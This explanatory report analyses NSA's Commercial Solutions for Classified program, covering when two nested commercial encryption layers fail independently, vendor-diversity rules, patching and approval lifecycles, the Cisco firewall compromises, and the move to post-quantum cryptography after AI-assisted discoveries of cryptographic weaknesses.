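2. The inner encryptor encrypts the whole packet, including the server's address, and places the result in a new packet addressed to the inner encryptor at the other office. The new packet is 1,056 bytes long.
3. The packet crosses the gray network, which may be no more than a switch and a few cables in one rack. Somebody who tapped a cable there would see the addresses of the two inner encryptors and the ciphertext, with one layer of encryption left to break.
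4. The outer encryptor encrypts everything again under a different key. The packet grows to 1,112 bytes and now shows only the addresses of the outer encryptors.
5. The internet, which is the black network here, carries the packet to the other office.
6. The receiving outer encryptor checks that nobody has altered the packet and removes the outer layer, which returns it to gray. The inner encryptor makes its own check, removes the remaining layer and delivers the original 1,000 bytes to the red network.

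An eavesdropper on the internet can still record when the offices communicate and roughly how much they send.

The package allows the black network to be the internet or a network of a different security level, such as a government network that carries other classified data. One installation may also serve several red networks at different levels over the same physical equipment, provided that it prevents them from communicating with one another.

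MACsec is the other option for either tunnel. It encrypts Ethernet frames, the units of data sent over a local link, whereas IPsec encrypts the internet packets inside them. Ordinary internet routers do not forward Ethernet frames, so MACsec suits a private fiber between two buildings, or a telephone company's service that behaves like one. A customer with a private fiber could use MACsec for both tunnels. The two offices connected over the internet would normally need IPsec for at least the outer tunnel.

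The pair does not protect data after it is decrypted and returns to the red network. NSA gives the example of three sites, A, B and C, with a pair of commercial gateways between A and B and a HAIPE link between B and C. A message from A to C is unencrypted at B, where one kind of protection ends and the other starts. Even if both links are secure, anyone with access to the red equipment at B can read everything that passes through.

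### Keeping one mistake from opening both layers

The package includes firewalls, devices that compare each packet with a list of rules and drop whatever does not match. They are especially useful on the gray network because it should carry only encrypted traffic between known inner encryptors and some equipment management messages. If an inner encryptor failed and let a red packet through unencrypted, a gray firewall could stop it before the outer encryptor sent it out with only one layer of encryption. A Type 1 device handles the same fault with an alarm inside its housing.

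Firewalls also slow down an intruder moving in the other direction. An intruder who controls the outer encryptor can try to attack the inner one directly, perhaps through its management page. A firewall that passes only tunnel traffic to the inner encryptor blocks that route. This matters because taking over a gateway may be easier than breaking its encryption.

The two tunnels also have separate certificate authorities, the services that sign the gateways' digital certificates. With a single authority for both layers, an attacker who captured it could issue certificates for a false outer gateway and a false inner one, then impersonate the second office completely. Separate authorities force the attacker to capture two. (An annex covers a different arrangement, in which the gateways hold shared secret keys in advance.)

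The inner and outer equipment also have separate administrators. If one employee held both sets of passwords, a bribe or a convincing fake email could quickly expose both layers. With separate administrators, a dishonest one can disable one layer or copy its keys but needs a colleague's help to do the same to the other.

These measures address shared passwords, certificates and staff. They do not help if both gateways contain the same programming error, so there are further rules on using different manufacturers or code.

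### What the operator has to get right

The design assumes that the customer guards its gray equipment like classified equipment, even though all the data there is encrypted. An intruder who reaches that equipment has already passed the outer layer and could leave a recording device behind. The claim that an attacker must break two layers therefore holds only if locks and guards keep outsiders on the black network.

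Correct configuration is harder to guarantee. Commercial gateways are sold to banks and universities as well as intelligence agencies, so they usually have many features that a classified link does not need. A gateway may accept older algorithms to support old customers, or allow an administrator to log in from the internet. The laboratory tested it in one configuration, but the customer has to reproduce the safe settings on every gateway and keep them through each repair and software update. Type 1 equipment also depends on its users, but its manufacturer can leave dangerous options out of the device.

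The customer takes on other work that NSA does for a Type 1 device. Each component must undergo a supply-chain risk assessment under a process approved by the customer's authorizing official. Rules on physical security and TEMPEST still apply at the site. Even with two perfectly configured gateways from the components list, a badly placed computer could leak red data through its power cord.

The package allows Top Secret use only case by case. NSA rates the same public suite of algorithms as strong enough for information up to Top Secret, so the restriction more likely reflects the package's dependence on the customer. If much of the protection comes from the customer's guards, settings and staff, it makes sense for NSA to look at each customer before trusting it with the most damaging secrets.

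The program's largest assumption is that the customer is honest, because the customer's authorizing official signs the claim of compliance and its staff run the system. Separate administrators protect the customer against one bad employee, and continuous monitoring, described in an annex, helps it notice an intruder. Neither measure would stop the customer from sending NSA false network diagrams, or from removing the outer encryptor after receiving the acknowledgment letter.

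This assumption is reasonable for CSfC's original purpose, because an agency that encrypts its secrets wants the encryption to work and would mostly hurt itself by cheating. NSA is more careful when the other party is not part of the US government. It allows CSfC for classified exchanges with foreign partners if the United States owns and operates every component. Its program office says it is exploring the idea of having a partner nation run the far end. The mathematics of the two tunnels would be the same in both cases, but control of the equipment would differ.

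If a control on an AI chip is meant to stop a data center from breaking a rule, the data center's operator may have the strongest motive to defeat it. Two nested products would still help against outsiders, but an approval that rests on the operator's signed checklist would be weak evidence that the control is secure against the operator.

### Stored data and devices that leave their owner's control

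Under the Data at Rest package, a laptop user unlocks two layers of encryption, one after the other. Version 5.1.0 added a design in which two software products each encrypt the full disk. NSA considers the protection good enough to treat the device as unclassified while both layers are locked.

The package includes a warning that it protects the confidentiality of the data but not the integrity of a device outside an authorized user's control. For example, a hotel cleaner could take a laptop from a room, replace the program that asks for the passwords, and return the laptop. When the owner next typed both passwords, the altered program would store them. On a later visit, the cleaner could use them to get past both layers without breaking either.

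NSA therefore requires each organization to define when a device counts as "lost", even if it later comes back. The authorizing official sets the definition to fit the mission and the threats. An embassy might treat a laptop as lost after ten minutes in a stranger's hands, while a headquarters might still trust one left overnight in a locked office. The Multi-Site Connectivity design mostly avoids this problem because its equipment stays in guarded rooms. A laptop travels, and the second layer of encryption doesn't reveal whether somebody has tampered with it on the way.

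## When two layers of encryption count as independent

CSfC rests on the claim that an attacker who defeats one layer still has to do all the work of defeating the other. A common-mode failure occurs when a single cause defeats both layers. For example, one stolen password could open both gateways, a risk that NSA's rules on separate administrators address. Shared programming errors, shared parts and shared mathematics are harder to rule out.

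### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Knight and Leveson applied this definition to software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The definition suits equipment that wears out. Suppose each of two gateways has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a power-supply failure in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that both occur that week is 1 in a million. An engineer can check the assumption by counting failures across many gateways, and can find most exceptions, such as a shared power socket, by inspecting the equipment room.

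*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a later NASA-led study, accepts that spare hardware brings large gains when parts wear out independently, but does not assume the same for software. Every copy of a program contains the same design mistakes from its first day. Two different programs can also share a mistake because their programmers misread the same standard.

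Independence is even harder to establish against deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses the conditions. A flaw that one random packet in a million would trigger hardly matters in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows about it can send that packet every time. The attacker also doesn't have to break both layers at once, and can record today's traffic, break the outer layer next year, and break the inner layer ten years later. Engineers can learn little about these risks by counting failures in ordinary operation, and spies keep their successful attacks secret.

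### How correlation changes the odds

Let pA be the chance that a given attacker can defeat layer A during the life of an installation, and pB the same chance for layer B. The chance that the attacker can defeat both is:

P(both) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the two failures are associated. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the layers have equal chances of failure and always fail together.

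Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failure. The square root is then 0.09, so with a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both layers fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%. The table compares these products with ones that each have a 1% chance of failure.

| Correlation | Both fail, if each has a 10% chance | Both fail, if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.11 | 2.0% | 0.12% |
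| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

The pair of 10% products is safer than a single bespoke device with a 2% chance of failure only if the correlation between the two products' failures is below about 0.11. If the bespoke device has a 5% chance of failure, the pair is safer up to a correlation of about 0.44. Ranking the two models by this method therefore requires fairly good estimates of three failure rates and a correlation.

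Correlation also increases the risk of joint failure by a larger factor when the products are more reliable. A correlation of 0.3 makes joint failure 3.7 times as likely as it would be under independence if each product has a 10% chance of failing, and about 31 times as likely if each has a 1% chance. Better testing of each product still lowers the total risk, but a growing proportion of the remaining risk comes from causes the two products share.

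These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has published real values of pA, pB or ρ for a pair of CSfC products, or a comparable failure rate for a Type 1 device.

### What happened when 27 people wrote the same program

The best-known evidence on correlated mistakes comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer accepts the majority's answer. The method assumes that separately written programs will fail independently.

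Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

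Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given the individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers checked whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

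The pairs varied enormously. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one particular Irvine program failed on every one of those cases. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.59 for this pair. Another pair comes out at about 0.22. Yet there were 90 pairs with one program from each university in which both programs failed at least once, and 54 of those pairs never failed together. A buyer who picked two programs at random could have got an excellent pair or a nearly useless one, and the acceptance tests would not have revealed which. (These correlations describe failures on random inputs, so they cannot simply go into the formula as values for security products.)

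Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They said a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-program study, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

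In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They cited a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. That group had already collected the same kind of data from 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics favored, and had also rejected independence.

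The reply is persuasive on this narrow question, but diversity still reduced failures. In the original experiment, the average failure rate was about 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a group of three, roughly 17 times lower. For the NASA programs, diversity lowered the failure rate about 30-fold. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their problem, and their programs had at most 1,004 lines, far fewer than a commercial gateway's software.

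Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently at very high reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to make it an axiom. If a pair of programs failed together once in a billion hours, for example, a single test system would take more than 100,000 years on average to show one joint failure.

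### Why separate teams make coinciding mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is:

P(both) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that 90% of inputs cause no failures and each of the other 10% makes one program in ten fail. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.1%, ten times as many, even if the teams never talked to each other or copied any code.

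Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. The extra term is then the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Giving the teams different methods, tools or designs may therefore help more than only keeping them apart.

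The same mathematics applies to uncertainty about the attacker. Suppose two gateways share nothing, and half of the possible attackers have a 20% chance of defeating any given layer while the other half have no chance. The average chance for each layer is 10%, but the chance of defeating both is half of 20% × 20%, or 2%. This equals a correlation of about 0.11, enough to eliminate the pair's advantage over the 2% bespoke device. A customer who worries mainly about a few very capable governments should not use a failure rate averaged over all attackers.

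### The checks in the CSfC rules

The Multi-Site Connectivity package uses checks that a customer can make from product documents. NSA does not ask anyone to measure a correlation between the layers. Requirements MSC-PS-6, 7, 8 and 11 cover the use of different manufacturers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries (the ready-made code that performs the encryption), and of physically separate devices.

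Each check addresses a way both layers could fail together. With different manufacturers, one dishonest employee or one stolen software-signing key should not compromise both gateways. Different operating systems make it less likely that the same login flaw will open both, and different libraries make it less likely that both use the same faulty random number generator. Physical separation stops an intruder who controls one gateway from reading the other's keys out of shared memory.

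These checks are better at preventing shared code than shared mistakes. In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so working at separate organizations had not prevented them. But their students wrote everything from scratch, while commercial companies buy and reuse a lot of code. A rule against using the same library therefore removes a risk that the experiment did not include.

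### One manufacturer for both layers

NSA now also lets one manufacturer supply both layers, under conditions set out in its *CSfC Components List*. The manufacturer must show that the two products have sufficiently independent code and cryptographic implementations, and the code bases must be "significantly different". It must also document the products' similarities and differences in cryptographic hardware, operating system and other software, cryptographic libraries, and development teams. Finally, it must document how it keeps the supply-chain risk no greater than it would be with two vendors. NSA then decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

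In some respects this is stricter than the usual test, because NSA still accepts two different manufacturers as independent layers without requiring such a comparison. Two companies that buy the same encryption chip could therefore face less scrutiny than one company with two separate engineering teams.

The public list contains approvals for three companies:

| Manufacturer | One layer | Other layer |
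|---|---|---|
| KLC Group | CipherDriveOne Kryptr 1.1.0 | CipherDriveOne 2.0.1 with a KLC Advantech drive |
| Curtiss-Wright | Hardware encryption in the DTS1+ storage unit | Software encryption in the DTS1+ |
| Samsung | Built-in encryption on Galaxy devices | Knox File Encryption |

Samsung has three of the five approvals, for Android 14, 15 and 16, each with a different version of Knox File Encryption. All five are for stored data, and none covers a pair of network gateways.

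One of Curtiss-Wright's two layers is software and the other is hardware, so a programming error in the first is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in the second. On a Samsung phone, both layers run on the same device, so malicious software that took over Android while the user was logged in might read files that both layers had already unlocked. The Data at Rest package does not cover that weakness. It would matter much more for two checks inside one AI chip enclosure, because they would have to work while the chip was running.

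NSA asks people to contact its program office for the approval letters, so the public list does not show how different the code is or what NSA considered sufficient. A vendor's description is a poor substitute for these letters. Thales' *Quantum Resistant High Speed Network Encryption*, a 2023 brochure, recommends two encryptors from the same product family at each site, set to different modes. The modes have separately implemented policy and key-management engines, but both use AES-256, the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 256-bit key, and a customer can manage both from the same Thales console. Thales is not among the three companies with single-manufacturer approvals.

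### What two different gateways can still share

NSA requires the inner and outer components to be diverse but, according to its briefing, both may use IPsec. An error in the IPsec standard would then affect both layers. A difficult passage in the standard could also lead two programming teams into similar mistakes, as difficult geometry did with student programmers. The riskiest part is probably the code that reads connection requests, since it has to handle hostile input before authenticating the sender. Using MACsec for one layer reduces this overlap where the network allows it, although the two protocols can still use the same encryption algorithm.

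Another gap is that the four checks cover manufacturers, software and the separation of the devices, but not chips, so gateways from two companies can contain the same model of processor. If that processor's random number generator produced predictable results, both gateways might create guessable keys despite using different libraries. Each customer's required supply-chain assessment could reveal the shared processor, but only if the vendors disclose it and someone compares their answers.

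Open-source code raises a similar problem. Many manufacturers build their own operating systems on the Linux kernel, so two differently named systems may contain much of the same code. Both may also use the same open-source program to serve their management pages or negotiate connections. The rule on cryptographic libraries would not necessarily prevent this problem, because a flaw in such a program can let an intruder in without breaking the encryption. A list of every software component in each gateway would make the overlap much easier to find.

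Two layers can also share a weakness if the same laboratory tests both, because its staff may overlook the same kind of flaw twice. Gossamer, for example, tested both of Samsung's current layers. Even different laboratories follow the same public test activities for a given class of product. NSA's published conditions for single-manufacturer pairs do not cover the choice of laboratory.

Programming tools may also come to link manufacturers. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with many versions of the same program because language models have made them much cheaper to produce. If two manufacturers use the same model, the mistakes it tends to make could appear in both gateways, even if the companies share no staff or code. NSA asks a single manufacturer about its development teams, but its published list of topics does not mention AI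 tools.

### Both layers depend on the same mathematics

NSA requires both layers to use algorithms from its approved public suite, which has only one cipher for encrypting the traffic itself, AES-256. If an attacker found a practical way to recover AES-256 keys from intercepted traffic, using different manufacturers and libraries for the two layers would not help. The attacker could break the outer layer first and would know it had worked because the decrypted packets would carry the inner encryptors' expected addresses. The attacker could then break the inner layer the same way, so if one break took a month, both would take about two months.

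Nesting would help against some weaker attacks, such as one that works only with a large amount of known plaintext. The outer layer might resist that attack because most of what it encrypts is random-looking ciphertext from the inner layer.

The public-key methods the gateways use to agree on keys are probably a more urgent concern. Suppose both tunnels use elliptic-curve cryptography, a common family of these methods, and an eavesdropper has recorded everything since the tunnels started. A practical attack on elliptic curves would reveal the outer tunnel's key from its opening exchange. Decrypting the outer tunnel would expose the inner tunnel's opening exchange, and the same attack would work again. But if one tunnel had already moved to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist quantum computers, the eavesdropper would need a second, unrelated breakthrough.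 Secret keys shared in advance also prevent this attack if the gateways derive their traffic keys from them and not from a public-key exchange alone.

The risk became much less hypothetical on December 2, 2026. That day, NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat to it.

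*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in certain algorithms that secure internet traffic. Because the problem is mathematical and not a programming error, every correct implementation of those algorithms has it. The companies said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

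Others have been more specific, but not officially. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that he had been briefed and that people should assume anything using elliptic-curve cryptography or RSA, another widely used public-key method, was affected. NSA's guidance fits that remark only loosely. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance tells operators to remove several methods that are not approved for national security systems, without saying that anyone has broken them. The guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move. This would be strange advice if an attack needed little computation to break RSA keys of every size, though it might make sense if larger keys made the attack much harder. The public record does not show whether the weaknesses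 affect any algorithm that CSfC allows.

A single-layer Type 1 device that uses the same public algorithms would have the same weakness, so the possibility of a mathematical break is not in itself a reason to prefer Type 1. Some Type 1 arrangements would be less exposed, including those in which NSA gives both ends a secret key in advance. A device with a classified algorithm might also be unaffected, but outsiders cannot tell whether its mathematics is related to that of the public algorithms.

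The two layers will not become mathematically independent if both switch to the same new algorithms. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Shortly before the December announcements, Anthropic published separate research on lattices. Matishak and Martin report that the company says the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged, and the two companies say the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice research.

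Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an improved attack on AES with fewer rounds, the repeated scrambling steps that give the cipher its strength. The attack affects no system in use, and the full AES-256 has 14 rounds. Such results can be hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts the AES attack with another from the same work that recovers keys within hours, which anyone can confirm by running the code. A small theoretical speed-up against AES may need a formal proof, and human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

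Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness now depends more on being able to change algorithms quickly than on trusting any one of them. For CSfC, this means that both gateways must be replaceable or upgradable at short notice, because a second layer that uses the same algorithm gives very little extra time to respond.

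## How approval is kept valid when flaws are found and algorithms change

An evaluator examines one version of a product. When the maker later fixes a flaw, nobody has examined the fixed version. The owner can keep the examined version with its known flaw, or install the fixed one largely on trust.

The labels on approval lists don't show all of this. NSA's components list includes several Cisco gateways that run "ASA 9.20", Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance software for firewalls and VPNs. Cisco keeps publishing new builds under that number. In its interim release notes, Cisco (2025) dates build 9.20.3.20 to April 30, 2025, several months after NIAP certified version 9.20 on those gateways. Among other defects, the build fixed a fan light that stayed off while the fan was running. That repair probably has no effect on security, but any change to the code can introduce a new flaw.

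### Time limits and promises in CSfC

CSfC relies on periodic checks and, between them, on the vendor's promise to fix flaws. A NIAP certificate expires, but the vendor can extend it through a maintenance update, a shorter review of what has changed. On NSA's list, these extensions commonly come about two years after certification. Some products certified in 2022 and 2023 have no extension listed, although NSA's *Archived Components List* warns that the agency is still updating both lists.

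NIAP changed its rules on known flaws in May 2025. A product can now fail to get a listing mainly because of "crucial" vulnerabilities. According to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, an account by a testing laboratory, a crucial flaw meets three conditions:

- The evaluated part of the product uses the flawed component in its evaluated configuration.
- An attacker can exploit the flaw remotely.
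- The flaw affects the encryption, leaks keys or passwords, lets an attacker bypass a login or gain privileges, or lets an attacker run code.

Previously, any security-relevant flaw could block a listing. NIAP can still require a fix for a less serious flaw, and laboratories must still report them all.

The laboratory searches for known flaws no more than 30 days before NIAP lists the product. If the vendor cannot fix a crucial flaw in time, the laboratory submits a plan with a timetable. The vendor must apply a patch if one exists. Otherwise it can remove or disable the affected feature, or give users instructions for avoiding the flaw. NIAP also removes products that their vendors no longer actively support.

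After a product is listed, keeping its approval valid depends heavily on the vendor's agreement with NSA to fix vulnerabilities "in a timely fashion". NSA's public page does not specify a number of days, but NSA considers a vendor's past willingness to fix flaws when it decides on new products, so a vendor that neglects patches could lose later sales. The customer's yearly re-registration does not include a new test of the software.

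NSA sometimes prefers supported software to evaluated software. A laboratory tested Cisco's virtual gateway on version 7.0 of ESXi, a VMware product that runs several virtual computers on one machine. NSA tells customers in a note to use ESXi 8.0 instead and to request a deviation from the rule that requires the evaluated configuration, probably because VMware no longer supports 7.0. Customers who followed the original certificate exactly would have a less secure system.

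When NSA moves a product to the archived list, customers cannot use it in new registrations, and existing users have two years to replace it.

### What the public record shows about Type 1 updates

A field-reprogrammable encryptor can accept new software without returning to the factory. A well-designed one checks each update's digital signature before running it. Only the holder of a secret signing key can produce that signature, so the key holder decides what software the encryptor will run.

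In AFCEA's *The Rising Urgency for Encryption Modernization on High Assurance Systems*, Mike Blakely, an executive at the encryptor vendor Viasat, writes that software and firmware updates can keep an encryptor current until it reaches the limits of its hardware, and then the owner has to replace it. Some vendors supply tools that update many encryptors during one maintenance period and report which updates succeeded.

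Less is public about NSA's side. Under the traditional program described in the 2010 glossary, NSA must approve any change to the security equipment, presumably including software patches. Public documents do not show how long approval takes, or whether NSA re-examines the whole device or only the change. If NSA kept the source code from its original examination, it could focus on the changed lines. Approval of an urgent patch might therefore take a day or several months.

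NSA could also withdraw a model that depends on government keys by no longer supplying them. Each unit would become unusable when its last key expired. A CSfC customer normally controls its own certificate authorities, so an archived gateway will keep working until the customer removes it.

| Event | CSfC | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor issues a patch | The customer installs it, and NIAP may review the changes later | NSA controls changes, but its approval times are not public |
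| An evaluation expires | The vendor extends it or seeks a new one, or the product loses its listing | NSA does not appear to publish a comparable list of expiry dates |
| NSA withdraws a product | Existing users have two years to replace it | NSA can set its own terms and may be able to withhold keys |
| Someone loses a network device | The customer revokes its certificates and replaces any shared keys | Users report the loss, and the responsible official can order new keys |

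### The attacks on Cisco firewalls

In May 2025, several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. In an account first published on September 25, Cisco (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws in the VPN web server. One gave attackers access without authorization, and the other let them run their own code. Together, the flaws could give a remote attacker full control without a password. The attackers turned off logging, intercepted administrators' commands and deliberately crashed devices to prevent analysis. On some older models, they also changed the start-up code so their access would survive restarts and software upgrades.

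The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued emergency directive *ED 25-03* the same day. It gave agencies until the end of the next day to submit memory copies from their public-facing ASA hardware and install updates. Agencies had until September 30 to disconnect models whose support had ended or was about to end, and were required to install later updates within 48 hours. The directive does not apply to national security systems, so its deadlines did not bind CSfC customers.

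The table compares Cisco's findings with NSA's lists of VPN gateways that run ASA software.

| Models | What Cisco reported | Status in CSfC |
|---|---|---|
| 5512-X, 5515-X, 5585-X | Attackers compromised them in the 2025 campaign | NSA removed the last listing in May 2019 |
| 5525-X, 5545-X, 5555-X | Attackers compromised them in the 2025 campaign | NSA removed version 9.12 on July 26, 2023, and existing users had until July 26, 2025 |
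| Firepower 1000, 2100, 4100 and 9300; Secure Firewall 3100 | No evidence of compromise in 2025, but an implant affected them in 2026 | Version 9.20 is on the current list |

Cisco found the 2025 compromises on devices running version 9.12 or 9.14. When Cisco joined the investigation in May, NSA's rules still allowed a CSfC customer to run a 5525-X on version 9.12. The two-year allowance ended two months before Cisco published its findings, so NSA's retirement rule would have required customers to remove these models before the public warning, but not before the attacks.

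The newer gateways ran the same vulnerable software. NIAP certified version 9.20 on them between November 2024 and January 2025. The first 9.20 build to fix all the flaws listed in Cisco's announcement was 9.20.4.10, which came after the April 2025 build mentioned above. So the evaluated software almost certainly contained at least the unauthorized-access flaw, which the evaluation did not catch.

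The customers were not necessarily exposed, because an attacker could use these flaws only if the device had VPN web services turned on, and an encrypted link between two offices does not need those services. If the evaluated configuration also left them off, the flaws might not count as crucial under NIAP's rule. Neither Cisco nor CISA reports a breach of a CSfC installation.

In 2025, Cisco had seen no successful compromise of models with Secure Boot, which checks the start-up software for unauthorized changes. By April 23, 2026, that finding was out of date. CISA (2026) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, malware that targets Firepower and Secure Firewall devices. It survives patches and restarts, and lets attackers return without exploiting the original flaws again. Apostol (2026) reports in *Attackers Breach US Agency via Cisco Firepower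 and Secure Firewall Devices* that attackers used it to keep access to a US agency's network for months.

According to Cisco (2026), the attackers had entered before customers installed the September 2025 fixes. They hid the implant in the base operating system beneath the firewall software. An infected gateway could therefore run build 9.20.4.10, the recommended fix in 2025, and still pass a compliance checklist's version check. Cisco now recommends reinstalling from a clean copy of build 9.20.4.30 or later for this version. If a compromise is confirmed, the owner should also replace every password, certificate and key. The ordinary restart commands leave the implant in place, although unplugging the power cord removes it.

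### What an intruder in the outer layer would gain

Suppose attackers had taken over the outer gateway in one of the agency's two offices. Like someone tapping the gray network, they could record messages that had only one layer of encryption left and hope to break it later. They could also cut the link. They might steal the outer gateway's keys and its administrators' passwords. From there they could try to attack the inner gateway, as far as the gray firewall's rules allowed.

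Attackers who controlled only the outer gateway would not get the message contents or the inner gateway's keys. If they took over the inner gateway, they could read the red data, but they would first need to reach it through the outer layer or from the red network. Full control of a single-layer Type 1 encryptor would expose red data immediately. Its designers can make this less likely by leaving out features such as a web server for remote users.

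The second layer therefore gives the customer time to respond, but the inner gateway isn't allowed to protect classified traffic alone. The customer has to stop the traffic while it reinstalls the outer gateway's software, or keep a clean, approved spare ready.

### Changing algorithms by 2030

The move to quantum-resistant algorithms requires changes to nearly every device, including those with no known flaw. CNSA 2.0 is the suite of public algorithms that NSA has chosen for this purpose, and CNSA 1.0 is the older suite that it replaces. NSA (2026) announced on October 1 that new commercial equipment for national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. Agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support them by 2030. atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027* describes a separate timetable for product evaluations:

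| Date | Change at NIAP |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | No new evaluations of products that fail to meet at least CNSA 1.0 |
| July 1, 2027 | No new listings for those products |
| January 1, 2028 | No new evaluations unless every cryptographic function meets CNSA 2.0 |
| January 1, 2029 | No new listings for products that do not meet CNSA 2.0 |

The two timetables do not quite match. During 2027, a vendor can start evaluating a gateway that supports only CNSA 1.0, even though an agency buying new equipment will generally need one that supports quantum-resistant algorithms. From 2028, NIAP's test is the stricter of the two because it covers every cryptographic function. Certificates for products that do not meet even CNSA 1.0 last at most two years and cannot be extended through maintenance updates, so these products will lose their listings even if their vendors fix ordinary flaws promptly.

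CSfC's rules are changing more gradually. The latest capability packages treat quantum-resistant algorithms mainly as an objective. NSA's *Capability Package & Annex Schedule* lists a future annex on symmetric keys, with no release date. The annex would update the rules for mixing a pre-shared secret key into the IPsec key exchange. This protection is probably only a stopgap for military users. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography* describes a November 2025 Department of War memorandum that sets a 2030 phase-out date for pre-shared keys.

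NSA's schedule has not been very reliable. The agency expected to release version 5.1 of the Data at Rest package in September 2025 but published it in March 2026. It published the Campus WLAN update two months early. A vendor that waits for the final package before designing a gateway could lose half a year.

Hardware may be the main obstacle to upgrading old Type 1 encryptors. The main quantum-resistant signature method in CNSA 2.0 produces 4,627-byte signatures, compared with 96 bytes for the elliptic-curve signatures in CNSA 1.0. An encryptor with little memory, or with a chip that performs only the old calculations, may not be able to handle them. A replacement must also fit an existing rack or vehicle and communicate with old encryptors during the transition. Blakely suggests replaceable encryption modules, which would make the next upgrade, in five to ten years, less disruptive. That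 would suit a vendor of new encryptors, but it would also let an agency discard less equipment.

If a device verifies updates with elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker who breaks that method can forge an update that the device will accept. If the signature check is in rewritable memory, a normal update can replace it. But if the manufacturer built the check permanently into the chip, the owner may have to replace the device, even when the rest of its software could support the new algorithms.

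Stern (2026), who leads NSA's work on quantum resistance, told a conference in March 2026 that NSA expected no major revisions to the CNSA 2.0 list during the transition. The AI-assisted discoveries announced in December have not changed the list, but they make it riskier to buy equipment whose algorithms can be changed only once.

### When AI finds flaws faster

AI systems that find and exploit flaws quickly make delays in patching more dangerous. They can also help an attacker compare a patched program with the old version, work out what the vendor fixed, and attack owners who have not yet updated. Blakely cites AI-enabled exploitation tools as one reason operators should prepare for fast updates. The other response is to build smaller devices with fewer flaws to find and examine them more closely before use.

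As a rough calculation, suppose that attackers learn of 12 usable flaws a year in each commercial gateway, and that each flaw stays open for five days. If no two flaws in the same gateway are open at once, each gateway is exposed for 60 days a year. If the two gateways' exposures are independent, both are exposed at once for about 10 days a year. A Type 1 encryptor with one such flaw a year and a 90-day wait for an approved patch is exposed for 90 days a year.

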